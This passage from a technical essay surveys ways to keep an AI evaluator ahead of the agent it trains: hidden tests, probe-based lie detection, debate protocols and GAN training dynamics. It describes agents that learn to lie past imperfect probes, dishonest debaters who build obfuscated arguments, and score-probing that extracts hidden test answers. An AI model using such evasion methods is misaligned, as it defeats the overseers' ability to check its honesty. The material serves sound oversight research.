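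Hidden tests give immediate results, but they become less useful with repeated use. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and the agent sees only its total score. It submits any set of answers, then changes one answer at a time and notes whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 submissions, it knows every answer. Training can have a similar effect even if the agent has no such plan, because it reinforces whatever raised the score.

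Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how long a hidden test stays reliable. In one argument, they count the bits the evaluator has revealed. Suppose a bad model would pass a fresh test by luck one time in a billion. If the evaluator's earlier replies total *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* possible sets of replies, so a model chosen using them has at most a 2^*k* in a billion chance of passing by luck. This bound is about one in a million after ten pass-or-fail verdicts, but after 30 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

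Verdicts that are nearly always the same reveal much less. If the evaluator retires the test after the second failure, 1,000 verdicts can form only about 500,000 different records, and the bound is still about one in 2,000.

A second method, Thresholdout, compares a model's result on public data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reveals only that. If they aren't, it returns a figure with random noise added. With *n* hidden examples, it can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of times it exposes overfitting grows no faster than *n*². This condition matters in training, which constantly pushes the agent to overfit. Dwork and colleagues also cite a result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep answering accurately for more than about *n*² questions if an adversary who knows the true distribution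 of the data chooses them. With 1,000 hidden examples, that limit is a million questions, ignoring constant factors, and a training run that scored 1,000 answers per step would reach it in 1,000 steps. Most training is less effective at exploiting the answers than that adversary, but a hidden test is still much safer as an occasional audit than as a source of reward.

### Why the tests have to cover more over time

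Hiding the questions doesn't help with subjects the evaluator never thought to test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a company that trains its AI model to score well. Each knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task in secret, the company prepares for everything it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

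This works like a bluff, and repeated testing exposes it. Suppose there are *N* tasks in all, and the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each of *t* rounds. If the company knows every task and starts with the right view of how much each one matters, the loss to society is at most

4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

where *B* is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. The loss can't exceed *B* anyway, so the bound says something only while *kt* is less than *N*/3. With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, it runs out after 13 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks makes the secret last longer but makes each score noisier.

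An evaluator can't find its blind spots by studying scores on the tasks it already has. Truong and colleagues suggest several outside sources, including coverage audits and user reports of failures that no benchmark had predicted. The evaluator then shifts its tests towards the gaps. They simulated this with 400 tasks built from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an evaluator that at first knew only four of the eight underlying skills. With a fixed range of tasks, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds. When the evaluator moved 10% or 20% of its testing towards a new gap each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

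The simulation assumes that the evaluator finds its larger gaps more often than its smaller ones. This is reasonable for failures that annoy people but doubtful for ones that please them, because an agent that games its evaluator well may generate few complaints. OpenAI found, for example, that its early users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Looking inside the agent

A developer can also examine how the agent produces its work. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict something, such as whether a statement is a lie. Bricman thought that an oversight league could manage without such tools, but that giving them only to the evaluator might preserve its advantage over the agent. This is practical because the developer holds the agent's weights and needn't show the agent anything.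 Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can make some models safe without access to their internals, which is a theoretical reason to give the evaluator that access.

But once a probe affects the reward, the agent learns from the probe's outputs without seeing the probe itself. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to such training: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training rewards both honest thoughts and dishonest ones that the probe misses.

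Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes an agent honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a true and a false reply. In one, an executive asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's instructions record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a probe to detect lies using 5% of the examples, then used it to label the rest. The agent was a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

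Reinforcement learning produced agents that lied in most of their replies whenever the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With a probe that caught 57%, 93% of one agent's replies were lies, and with a probe that caught 95%, 8% were. If the probe missed lies at random, the inspection formula would apply and the threshold would be lower. A lie gains 1 point over the truth if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, so lying would score worse on average than telling the truth once the probe caught more than a third of lies. The threshold was probably higher because a probe's misses follow a pattern, and an agent that explores can learn to tell only the lies the probe misses.

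Two other choices reduced lying by limiting the agent's search. A strong KL penalty, which kept the agent close to an honest starting point, pushed lying towards zero when the probe caught about 70% of lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the largest models. Training on fixed pairs of replies, which gives the agent no chance to explore, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

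Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading networks' internals, reported a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards* (2026). It used probes to reward Google's Gemma-3-12B for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the agent couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations. False claims fell by 58%, but only about 10 of those percentage points came from the agent making fewer of them in the first place. Most of the rest came from corrections that the system prompted as the agent wrote, and from later text that no longer built on the errors. After training, the probes worked equally well on the agent's own activations.

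However, that run lasted about 360 steps, fewer than Liu and colleagues' agents needed to find their trick. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports that in robotics, selecting actions for a high score on internal features raised that score without making the robot more successful.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that nobody yet knows how quickly training breaks these tools. He expects that after training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably train a new one that works. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because each new probe blocks another way to evade detection, and the agent may end up with activations that no simple probe can read. An oversight league would retrain its evaluator repeatedly in this way to keep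 it ahead. Byrnes sees a possible exception if the reward changes only a system's goals and not the beliefs that the probe reads, but language models have no such division.

Bricman's suggestion therefore makes more sense for auditing than for reward. A developer could use a few frozen probes in training and keep others out of it, as Cundy and Gleave recommend for monitors in general. Even the held-out probes would slowly leak information into training. Whenever an agent fails an audit and the developer changes the training until an agent passes, this selects for agents that pass, and some of them will pass because the probes don't detect what is wrong.

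## Debate: setting a second player against the first

Labels, hidden tests and random checks help an evaluator that can recognise an error once it looks in the right place. In a long piece of work, finding that place may be the hard part. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second AI find it. The second AI is as capable as the first and wins when the first loses.

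In the original debate game, two AI debaters see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. Later papers call the debaters Alice and Bob, and Alice usually defends an answer while Bob attacks it.

For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. But if both debaters play well, each has made the strongest reply available, so its outcome is evidence about all the other lines. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a single move by a Go champion can still see who wins when two champions play the game out.

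The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. Theory can show which conditions would make it true.

### Narrowing a billion steps to one

Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a computation with 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion. The judge has time to check only one step. Alice states the final result and the state of the computation halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob points to one that does. Alice then gives the state in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. After 30 halvings, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

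An eight-step computation shows why Alice can't defend a false answer. It starts from 1, and each step doubles the number and subtracts 13 if the result is 13 or more. The correct sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, but Alice claims that it ends in 10. She truthfully says that the number after four steps is 3, so Bob picks the second half. She truthfully says that the number after six steps is 12, so Bob picks the last two steps. Now she has to say what comes between 12 and 10. If she says 11, Bob points to the last step, because doubling 11 and subtracting 13 gives 9. If she says 5, the last step is correct, but Bob points to the step from 12 to 5. If Alice is honest, every step that Bob could pick is correct.

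If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the same method works for computations that nobody could run. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a 300-digit number. She also says how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 1,000 halvings, only one number is in dispute, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

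Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time, as long as both debaters play perfectly. The proof uses the fact that every question in PSPACE can take the form

is there an *x*₁ such that for every *y*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that for every *y*₂ … the judge says yes?

Here Alice chooses each *x* and Bob chooses each *y*. Alice can win whatever Bob says if the answer is yes, and Bob can win whatever Alice says if it is no.

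Interactive proofs reach PSPACE with only one prover, but they require access to the steps of the evaluator's calculation. In the earlier proof about *g*, the evaluator calculated the formula at *x* = 10, although the claim was only about zeros and ones. A person can answer yes or no when asked whether a study is flawed, but has no answer that corresponds to 10. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem about single provers is false when the computation depends on a black box, which answers questions without showing how. Debate still works with a black box, because Bob's challenges lead to ordinary questions that a person can answer.

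### How little the judge has to read

A judge who checks only one step still has to find out which step to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, plus three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a billion gates, the total is 33 bits.

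Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, and Bob points to an error. They show that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. Conversely, any problem a judge can settle by inspecting that few bits is in PSPACE, if PSPACE is extended to allow a limited amount of fixed advice for each question length.

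No debate can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who inspects *k* bits, choosing each one in the light of those before it, can reach fewer than 2^*k* different bits across all possible debates. If the question has more bits than that, some of them can never affect the verdict. The judge must therefore inspect at least about 20 bits of a million-bit question. This is a minimum, though the paper gives it as the number needed however hard the problem is. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the guarantee is that 43 bits are enough, which is still very few.

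These theorems measure only how much the judge reads. Alice may have to write a trillion entries, and the proof assumes that Bob can always find the wrong one.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the billion-step example, Bob knew which half was wrong because he had run the computation himself. If he had to guess, he would have an even chance of choosing the half with the error at each halving, and would find the faulty step in only about one in a billion debates.

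In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how this problem came up when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. She picks a number *X* and splits her claim in two: there is no factor below *X*, and there is none above it. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one half of her claim is wrong. But to say which half, he has to know roughly where a factor is. If he could do this each time the range was halved, he would have factored the number.

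The judge can't reject every argument that Bob says has a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, the other says it contains an error somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano admit that the factoring example looks suspicious, because a claim about every possible factor is so different from an ordinary proof. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates.

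A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its error is. She picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends the sub-claim the same way, with a further sub-claim. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

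Honest arguments were also long. In one example, the argument was less than half written out and already contained about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it whenever its conclusion was wrong. The argument must therefore be either short enough to search or so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. Each of the main repairs to debate since then relies on one of these conditions.

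### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses arguments short enough for Bob to check in full. The honest debaters must run in polynomial time, and the judge does far less work than they do.

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob reads all of it and points to a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

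Bob can test each step by predicting what a human judge would say about it, so he never has to guess where the error is. If the argument has *T* steps, each honest debater does work on the order of *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgments does not depend on *T*. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The protocol uses cross-examination so that the judge doesn't have to read the argument. The judge asks separate copies of Alice about particular steps, and no copy can see what the others have said. Copies that make up their answers as they go are likely to contradict one another.

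A second version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She has to estimate how likely a human rater is to agree with her, for example 75%. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

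This version needs a limit on how much small changes in human judgment can affect the final answer. If the probability of each judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*δ. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² instead of with *T*. In the worst case, *K* is about as large as *T*, and the protocol doesn't reduce the number of human judgments.

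The number of judgments is constant but large. The published protocol collects 192*d*² log 100 judgments on the disputed step, where *d* is 150*K*. With *K* = 1, that is about 20 million. A tighter proof could presumably reduce this number a lot.

The more basic limit is that Alice must write her argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. For example, if its length is the cube of the original's, 10,000 steps become a trillion. Alice then has to break her claim into smaller ones and expand only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

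### Prover-estimator debate: asking for probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol for arguments too long to write out. Bob only has to say how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, and no longer has to say which one is false.

Suppose one of Alice's 100 sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice then chooses one to examine further, and her reward depends on how far Bob's estimate is from the truth. The one she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and her reward is very small. If she hides the error in the same way at the next level, Bob is off by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

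The full protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate matches her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says whether Bob's estimate for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim. Random draws turn his estimates into answers, and an agreed rule combines them into a verdict on the whole claim.
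4. If the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process. At the last level, human judgment replaces the random draws.

If Bob keeps giving false estimates, he must eventually contradict himself or the human judge. Because the stakes rise at every level, an honest Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

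An honest Alice can count on this only if she can answer every sub-claim she raises and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates have a limited effect on the conclusion. If either condition fails, she may lose with a correct answer, but a wrong answer still earns her little against a suitable Bob.

The proof that such a Bob exists has two drawbacks. First, his strategy assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims, so its size grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have far too many to list. Second, the proof constructs his strategy by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but training still has to find one. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), agents trained to play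 this game settled into degenerate strategies instead.

A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. It uses Bob's overall error on each sub-claim, instead of his error given the answers already drawn for the other sub-claims, and lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ from one level to the next.

The difference matters if Bob's errors are linked. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the majority decides, and Bob's estimate for each of the 66 is 10 percentage points too low. If his errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only about one of every 5,000 draws. But he could link his errors so that either none of the 66 papers fail or 17 of them, chosen at random, fail together. His estimate for each paper would still be only 10 points too low, but the majority would be wrong 39% of the time.

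Alice's pieces of evidence can be linked too. The 2025 version showed how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but the judge can't verify their independence by asking questions. The protocol's designers had already acknowledged this problem, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* develops it.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

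The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of problems more simply. It lets Bob reject an argument for being too fragile, even if he doesn't know whether it is true.

To measure fragility, Bob looks for sets of sub-claims that would overturn Alice's conclusion if her answers to all of them were wrong. Such a set is called a sensitive block. He gives each sub-claim a weight *t* of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

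ρ = minimum of *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_*q*, where the weights in every sensitive block total at least 1

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and a majority decides. She would lose her majority only if at least 17 of the 66 were wrong, leaving her with 49 or fewer. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single error overturns the majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50.

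Bob can also use these weights to search. If he picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, he hits any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers, he picks one at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so he finds one about one time in four. With 50 papers, he may succeed only one time in 50.

The protocol sets a limit on ρ and a number of levels, *d*.

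1. Alice states her answer, breaks the claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule doesn't turn those answers into the one she gave, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random according to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After *d* levels, the judge checks the last claim directly.

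An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument whose sensitivity stays within the limit at every level and she can answer all its sub-claims.

If Alice's original answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). To see why, suppose her answer at some level is false. The agreed rule gives the true answer when all the sub-answers are true, so at least one of her sub-answers is false. Correcting all the false ones would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level. If this happens *d* times in a row, the judge sees a false claim and Alice loses.

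### What three levels cost

Suppose each of the 99 papers depends on 99 further claims, and each of those depends on another 99. The full argument then ends in 99³, or 970,299, claims for the judge. With a sensitivity limit of 4, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and the number of runs needed for a 99% chance is

log(0.01) / log(1 − 1/64) ≈ 290

| Papers said to support each claim | Sensitivity used | Minimum chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 99% chance |
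|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 4 | 1 in 64 | About 290 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |

The judge checks one claim per run, so the robust argument takes about 290 checks instead of 970,299. Alice has more to do, because she answers 99 sub-claims at each of three levels in every run, or about 86,000 over 290 runs. As with the conference schedule, repeated checks can also lead the judge to reject honest work. A judge who wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would fail an honest Alice at least once in about 95% of such sets of runs.

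Deep arguments require many runs even when they are robust. With ten levels and a limit of 4, Bob would need nearly five million runs, a tiny fraction of the 99¹⁰ claims at the bottom but still a lot for one question.

The limit also stops the argument about RSA-2048. Alice needs all of her ranges to be free of factors, so splitting a range into *q* parts has a sensitivity of *q*. With a limit of 4 and three levels, she can divide the original range into at most 64 parts, each still far too large for anyone to check.

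Unfortunately, the same thing happens to correct mathematical proofs. A theorem that needs all 1,000 of its lemmas to be true has a sensitivity of 1,000. The prover-estimator debate paper suggests that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that rest on evidence. Li and colleagues argue that the restriction is natural for claims that rest on evidence, because nobody should trust a chain of uncertain human judgments that breaks if one of them is wrong. This seems right for a review of 99 papers, but it is less reassuring for a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions.

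### How the guarantees compare

| | Doubly-efficient | Prover-estimator | Sensitivity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an honest Alice needs | An argument she can write out in full, in steps that people can judge | A stable argument and correct answers to every sub-claim | An argument within the sensitivity limit and correct answers to every sub-claim |
| What Bob does | Finds the wrong step | Gives probabilities suited to Alice's strategy | Samples by a fixed rule |
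| Where the guarantee against wrong answers applies | On each question | On average over many questions | On each question |
| Main cost | Debaters' work grows with the length of the full argument | Size of Bob's strategy grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims | Number of runs grows as ρ^*d* |

Because prover-estimator debate gives only a Stackelberg guarantee, Bob has to adapt each time training changes Alice. The protocol's recommended training schedule therefore updates Bob several times for each update to Alice.

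In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's sampling rule works against every possible Alice, including one far more capable than him. The claim that honest play is a dominant strategy holds exactly for Alice when her answer is correct and she has a suitable argument, because she then wins every time. It holds only approximately for Bob, because if he happened to know which of the 66 papers was misreported, he would do better in a single run to pick it than to sample at random. But after 290 runs, random sampling catches a false answer at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy could improve on it by more than one percentage point.

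This version of debate hardly needs a second strong player. Bob doesn't have to know anything about the subject, and for a majority vote a short program could do his job. With a more complicated rule, though, he might have to consider an enormous number of sensitive blocks. The judge's advantage comes from the structure that the rules of the debate impose on Alice's argument, so it doesn't shrink as she gets better at arguing.

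Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends partly on when the debates take place. Irving and colleagues expected to use debate mainly in training, after which the AI would answer questions without an opponent. An average guarantee may be enough in that case, because what matters is how often training rewards the truth. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob also checks Alice's answers after training, and users trust her answer unless he objects, so a guarantee for each question is more valuable.

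### Why asking more cleverly doesn't help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can require much less checking. Their lower bound applies to any checker that sees Alice's whole argument, can question her without limit, and chooses each check based on the earlier ones.

The idea is to compare two worlds that look almost identical. In the first, Alice's original claim is true, and 66 of the 99 sub-claims are true at every level. In the second, her claim is false because 17 of those 66 sub-claims, chosen at random, are false. Each of the 17 is false because 17 of its own 66 supporting claims are false, and so on down to the bottom. Alice says the same things in both worlds.

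After three levels, any given claim at the bottom differs between the two worlds with probability at most (17/66)³, or about 1.7%. A checker that examines *m* of these claims therefore has at most a 1.7% × *m* chance of seeing any difference. To be right 99% of the time in both worlds, it has to examine at least 58. The protocol examines 290, about five times as many.

In general, if every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε must examine at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* claims. This assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different questions. The bound counts the claims that Bob examines as well as those that go to the judge. A Bob who could predict human judgments accurately might examine all 290 claims himself and show the judge only one that he thinks is false. So the bound sets a minimum for the total work of catching Alice, but not for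 the share that people have to do.

The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. The checker can learn what a person would say about a claim only by asking, and the answer reveals nothing about any other claim. Real judgments have patterns. For instance, someone who rejects a paper because of its data will probably reject other papers that use the same data. A protocol that could rely on such patterns might need fewer checks. Li and colleagues mention work by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that removes the need for a second debater when the judgments have a simple algebraic structure, but nobody has shown that human judgments have that structure.

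Interactive proofs avoid the bound by using the evaluator's code, which Li and colleagues think is implausible when the evaluator is a person. But the developer of a reward model has its code, so a single prover could in principle prove what the reward model would output for every claim at the bottom of a huge argument. The proof would establish only those outputs, including any errors in them.

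## Whether joint training keeps the evaluator ahead

The debate theorems describe players that already respond well to each other. Training has to produce such players by making small adjustments to two networks that start out playing badly. The best-studied case of an evaluator that learns alongside its opponent is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014.

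### The best possible discriminator

In a GAN, the generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an image is a real photograph. The generator plays the part of the agent and the discriminator that of the evaluator. The discriminator tries to maximise

average of log *D*(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over generated images

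and the generator tries to make the same quantity small.

Suppose an image *x* has probability *r* among real photographs and *g* among generated ones. It contributes *r* log *D* + *g* log(1 − *D*) to the total. This is largest when its slope is zero, which means *r*/*D* = *g*/(1 − *D*), so the best possible discriminator gives

*D*\*(*x*) = *r* / (*r* + *g*)

If an image is three times as common among real photographs as among generated ones, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, *r* equals *g* for every image, and the best possible discriminator always outputs 0.5.

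At the equilibrium of a GAN, the evaluator can only guess, which counts as success because generated samples no longer differ from real ones. In GAN theory, therefore, the evaluator's lead shrinks to nothing as the generator improves. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this equilibrium if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the algorithm can adjust the generated distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights instead and rarely brings the discriminator to its optimum.

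### When the evaluator is too far ahead

The theory suggests training the discriminator as far as possible before each update to the generator, but in practice this makes the generator's updates worse. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

An image with a million pixel values is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs probably occupy only a thin sheet within it. Generated images do too, because the generator typically starts from far fewer random numbers than an image has pixels. Two such sheets almost never overlap by more than a negligible amount, much as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at points. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, which outputs 1 on the real sheet and 0 on the generated one. A small change to almost any generated image doesn't alter its score,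 so the score provides no direction for improving the generator.

Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the signal from a discriminator that is nearly perfect. If it differs from the perfect one by less than ε, counting both its outputs and its slopes, the generator's gradient is smaller than

*M*ε / (1 − ε)

where *M* limits how strongly the generated images respond to changes in the generator's weights. With *M* = 1, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers this ceiling from 0.11 to 0.001.

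To test this, they trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. In one case the gradient shrank by a factor of 100,000 within 4,000 steps.

A common fix is to have the generator minimise −log *D*, which stays steep when the discriminator is confident, so the gradients grow instead of vanishing. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the discriminator's errors behave like independent random noise, the updates have infinite variance. They considered that assumption too strong, but in their experiments the gradients did become large and noisy, and the updates made the images visibly worse.

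All this seems to support Bricman's fourth assumption, that an agent can learn only from an evaluator slightly ahead of it. But whether a large lead prevents learning depends on how the evaluator expresses its judgment. Suppose every real image sits at the point 0 on a line and every generated image at the point θ. With the best possible discriminator, the original GAN objective has the same value whether θ is 10 or 1, so it doesn't reflect the generator's progress. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, falls from 10 to 1.

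*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) bases its evaluator, called a critic, on the Wasserstein distance. The critic can give any number as a score, but a limit on its weights keeps the score from changing too steeply. The paper recommends training the critic to its optimum, because a better critic gives more reliable gradients. The developer can then let the evaluator get as far ahead as they like. The range of leads at which an agent can still learn is therefore narrow for some kinds of feedback and wide for others.

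The same point applies to reinforcement learning, where the agent receives only scores. If an evaluator correctly gives all four answers to a prompt a zero, none of them beats the average and the agent learns nothing. Partial credit for the least bad answer would give the agent something to learn from.

But an evaluator that is useful for training may still be bad at judging finished work. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives an example in which a theoretically optimal critic gives its highest scores to points away from the real data, even though its gradients still point in a useful direction. A developer who used that critic to choose the best finished work would choose badly.

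### Looking ahead at the opponent's next moves

Even with a useful signal, two networks trained against each other can cycle instead of converging. Luke Metz and colleagues proposed unrolled GANs in 2016 to prevent this. Before each update to the generator, the trainer simulates several updates to the discriminator and adjusts the generator to do well against the simulated version. The trainer then discards the simulation and updates the real discriminator in the usual way.

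In one test, the real data formed eight clusters arranged in a circle. The ordinary generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator caught up. With ten simulated steps, the generator learned to produce all eight.

In this method the generator looks ahead, whereas in Bricman's future exploitation the evaluator does, so the GAN results are only indirect evidence for the proposal. They suggest that looking ahead reduces cycling, but they don't establish that it would put an evaluator in the lead. Simulating a few steps may also not be enough to expose a problem. Liu and colleagues' agents took hundreds of steps to find their trick, so a ten-step simulation would probably have missed it.

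### Letting the discriminator learn faster

Letting the discriminator learn faster is a way to favour it that takes less computation. Martin Heusel and colleagues did this in 2017 by giving each network its own learning rate. In their proof, the generator's rate becomes negligible relative to the discriminator's as training goes on, so the discriminator has time to adapt to each version of the generator. Training then converges to a local equilibrium under several conditions. With the generator held fixed, the discriminator must converge to a local optimum that shifts smoothly as the generator changes. The generator must also converge when trained against a discriminator that adapts in this way. The proof therefore assumes much of the stability that a developer would hope to prove.

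Tanner Fiez and Lillian Ratliff later showed that a fixed ratio between the two rates can be enough. Suppose the generator has a single adjustable number *x*, the discriminator has a single number *y*, and the discriminator's payoff is

−1.5*x*² + 2*xy* − 0.5*y*²

The generator is trained to lower this payoff. For any *x*, the discriminator does best with *y* = 2*x*, which makes the payoff 0.5*x*². Given this reply, the generator's best choice is *x* = 0. If both players learn at the same rate, though, any small departure from zero grows. If the discriminator learns more than three times as fast as the generator, and both take small steps, *x* and *y* return to zero.

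At a strict local min-max point, the discriminator's reply is a strict local best response, and the generator does strictly worse after any small move, once the discriminator replies to that move. Fiez and Ratliff proved that every such point has a finite threshold. Whenever the ratio of learning rates is above the threshold, training that starts close enough converges to the point. A large enough ratio generally makes other resting points unstable, so training tends to leave them.

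The guarantee is local, meaning that it holds only if training starts close enough to a resting point. Any starting point works in the example with *x* and *y*, but a large network may have many resting points, and nobody knows whether its initial weights are close enough to a good one. The theorem also doesn't give a single ratio that works for every game, and computing the threshold requires knowing the equilibrium.

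Requiring a strict best response also excludes some simple games, such as the game of checking citations or arithmetic. Once the agent uses its equilibrium mix in that game, every choice by the evaluator has the same expected payoff. Making the evaluator learn faster doesn't help there, and gradient training circles the equilibrium without settling. Some learning methods guarantee that the average of all past strategies approaches the equilibrium. An evaluator chosen at random from all its past versions could then hold the agent's payoff close to the value of the game, even though the newest version alone could not. This is a reason to keep using old evaluators as well as old agents.

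### Three limits on what training can achieve

Even if training reaches an equilibrium, the discriminator may have missed something important, because a network of limited size can make only a limited number of distinctions. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues made this precise in 2017.

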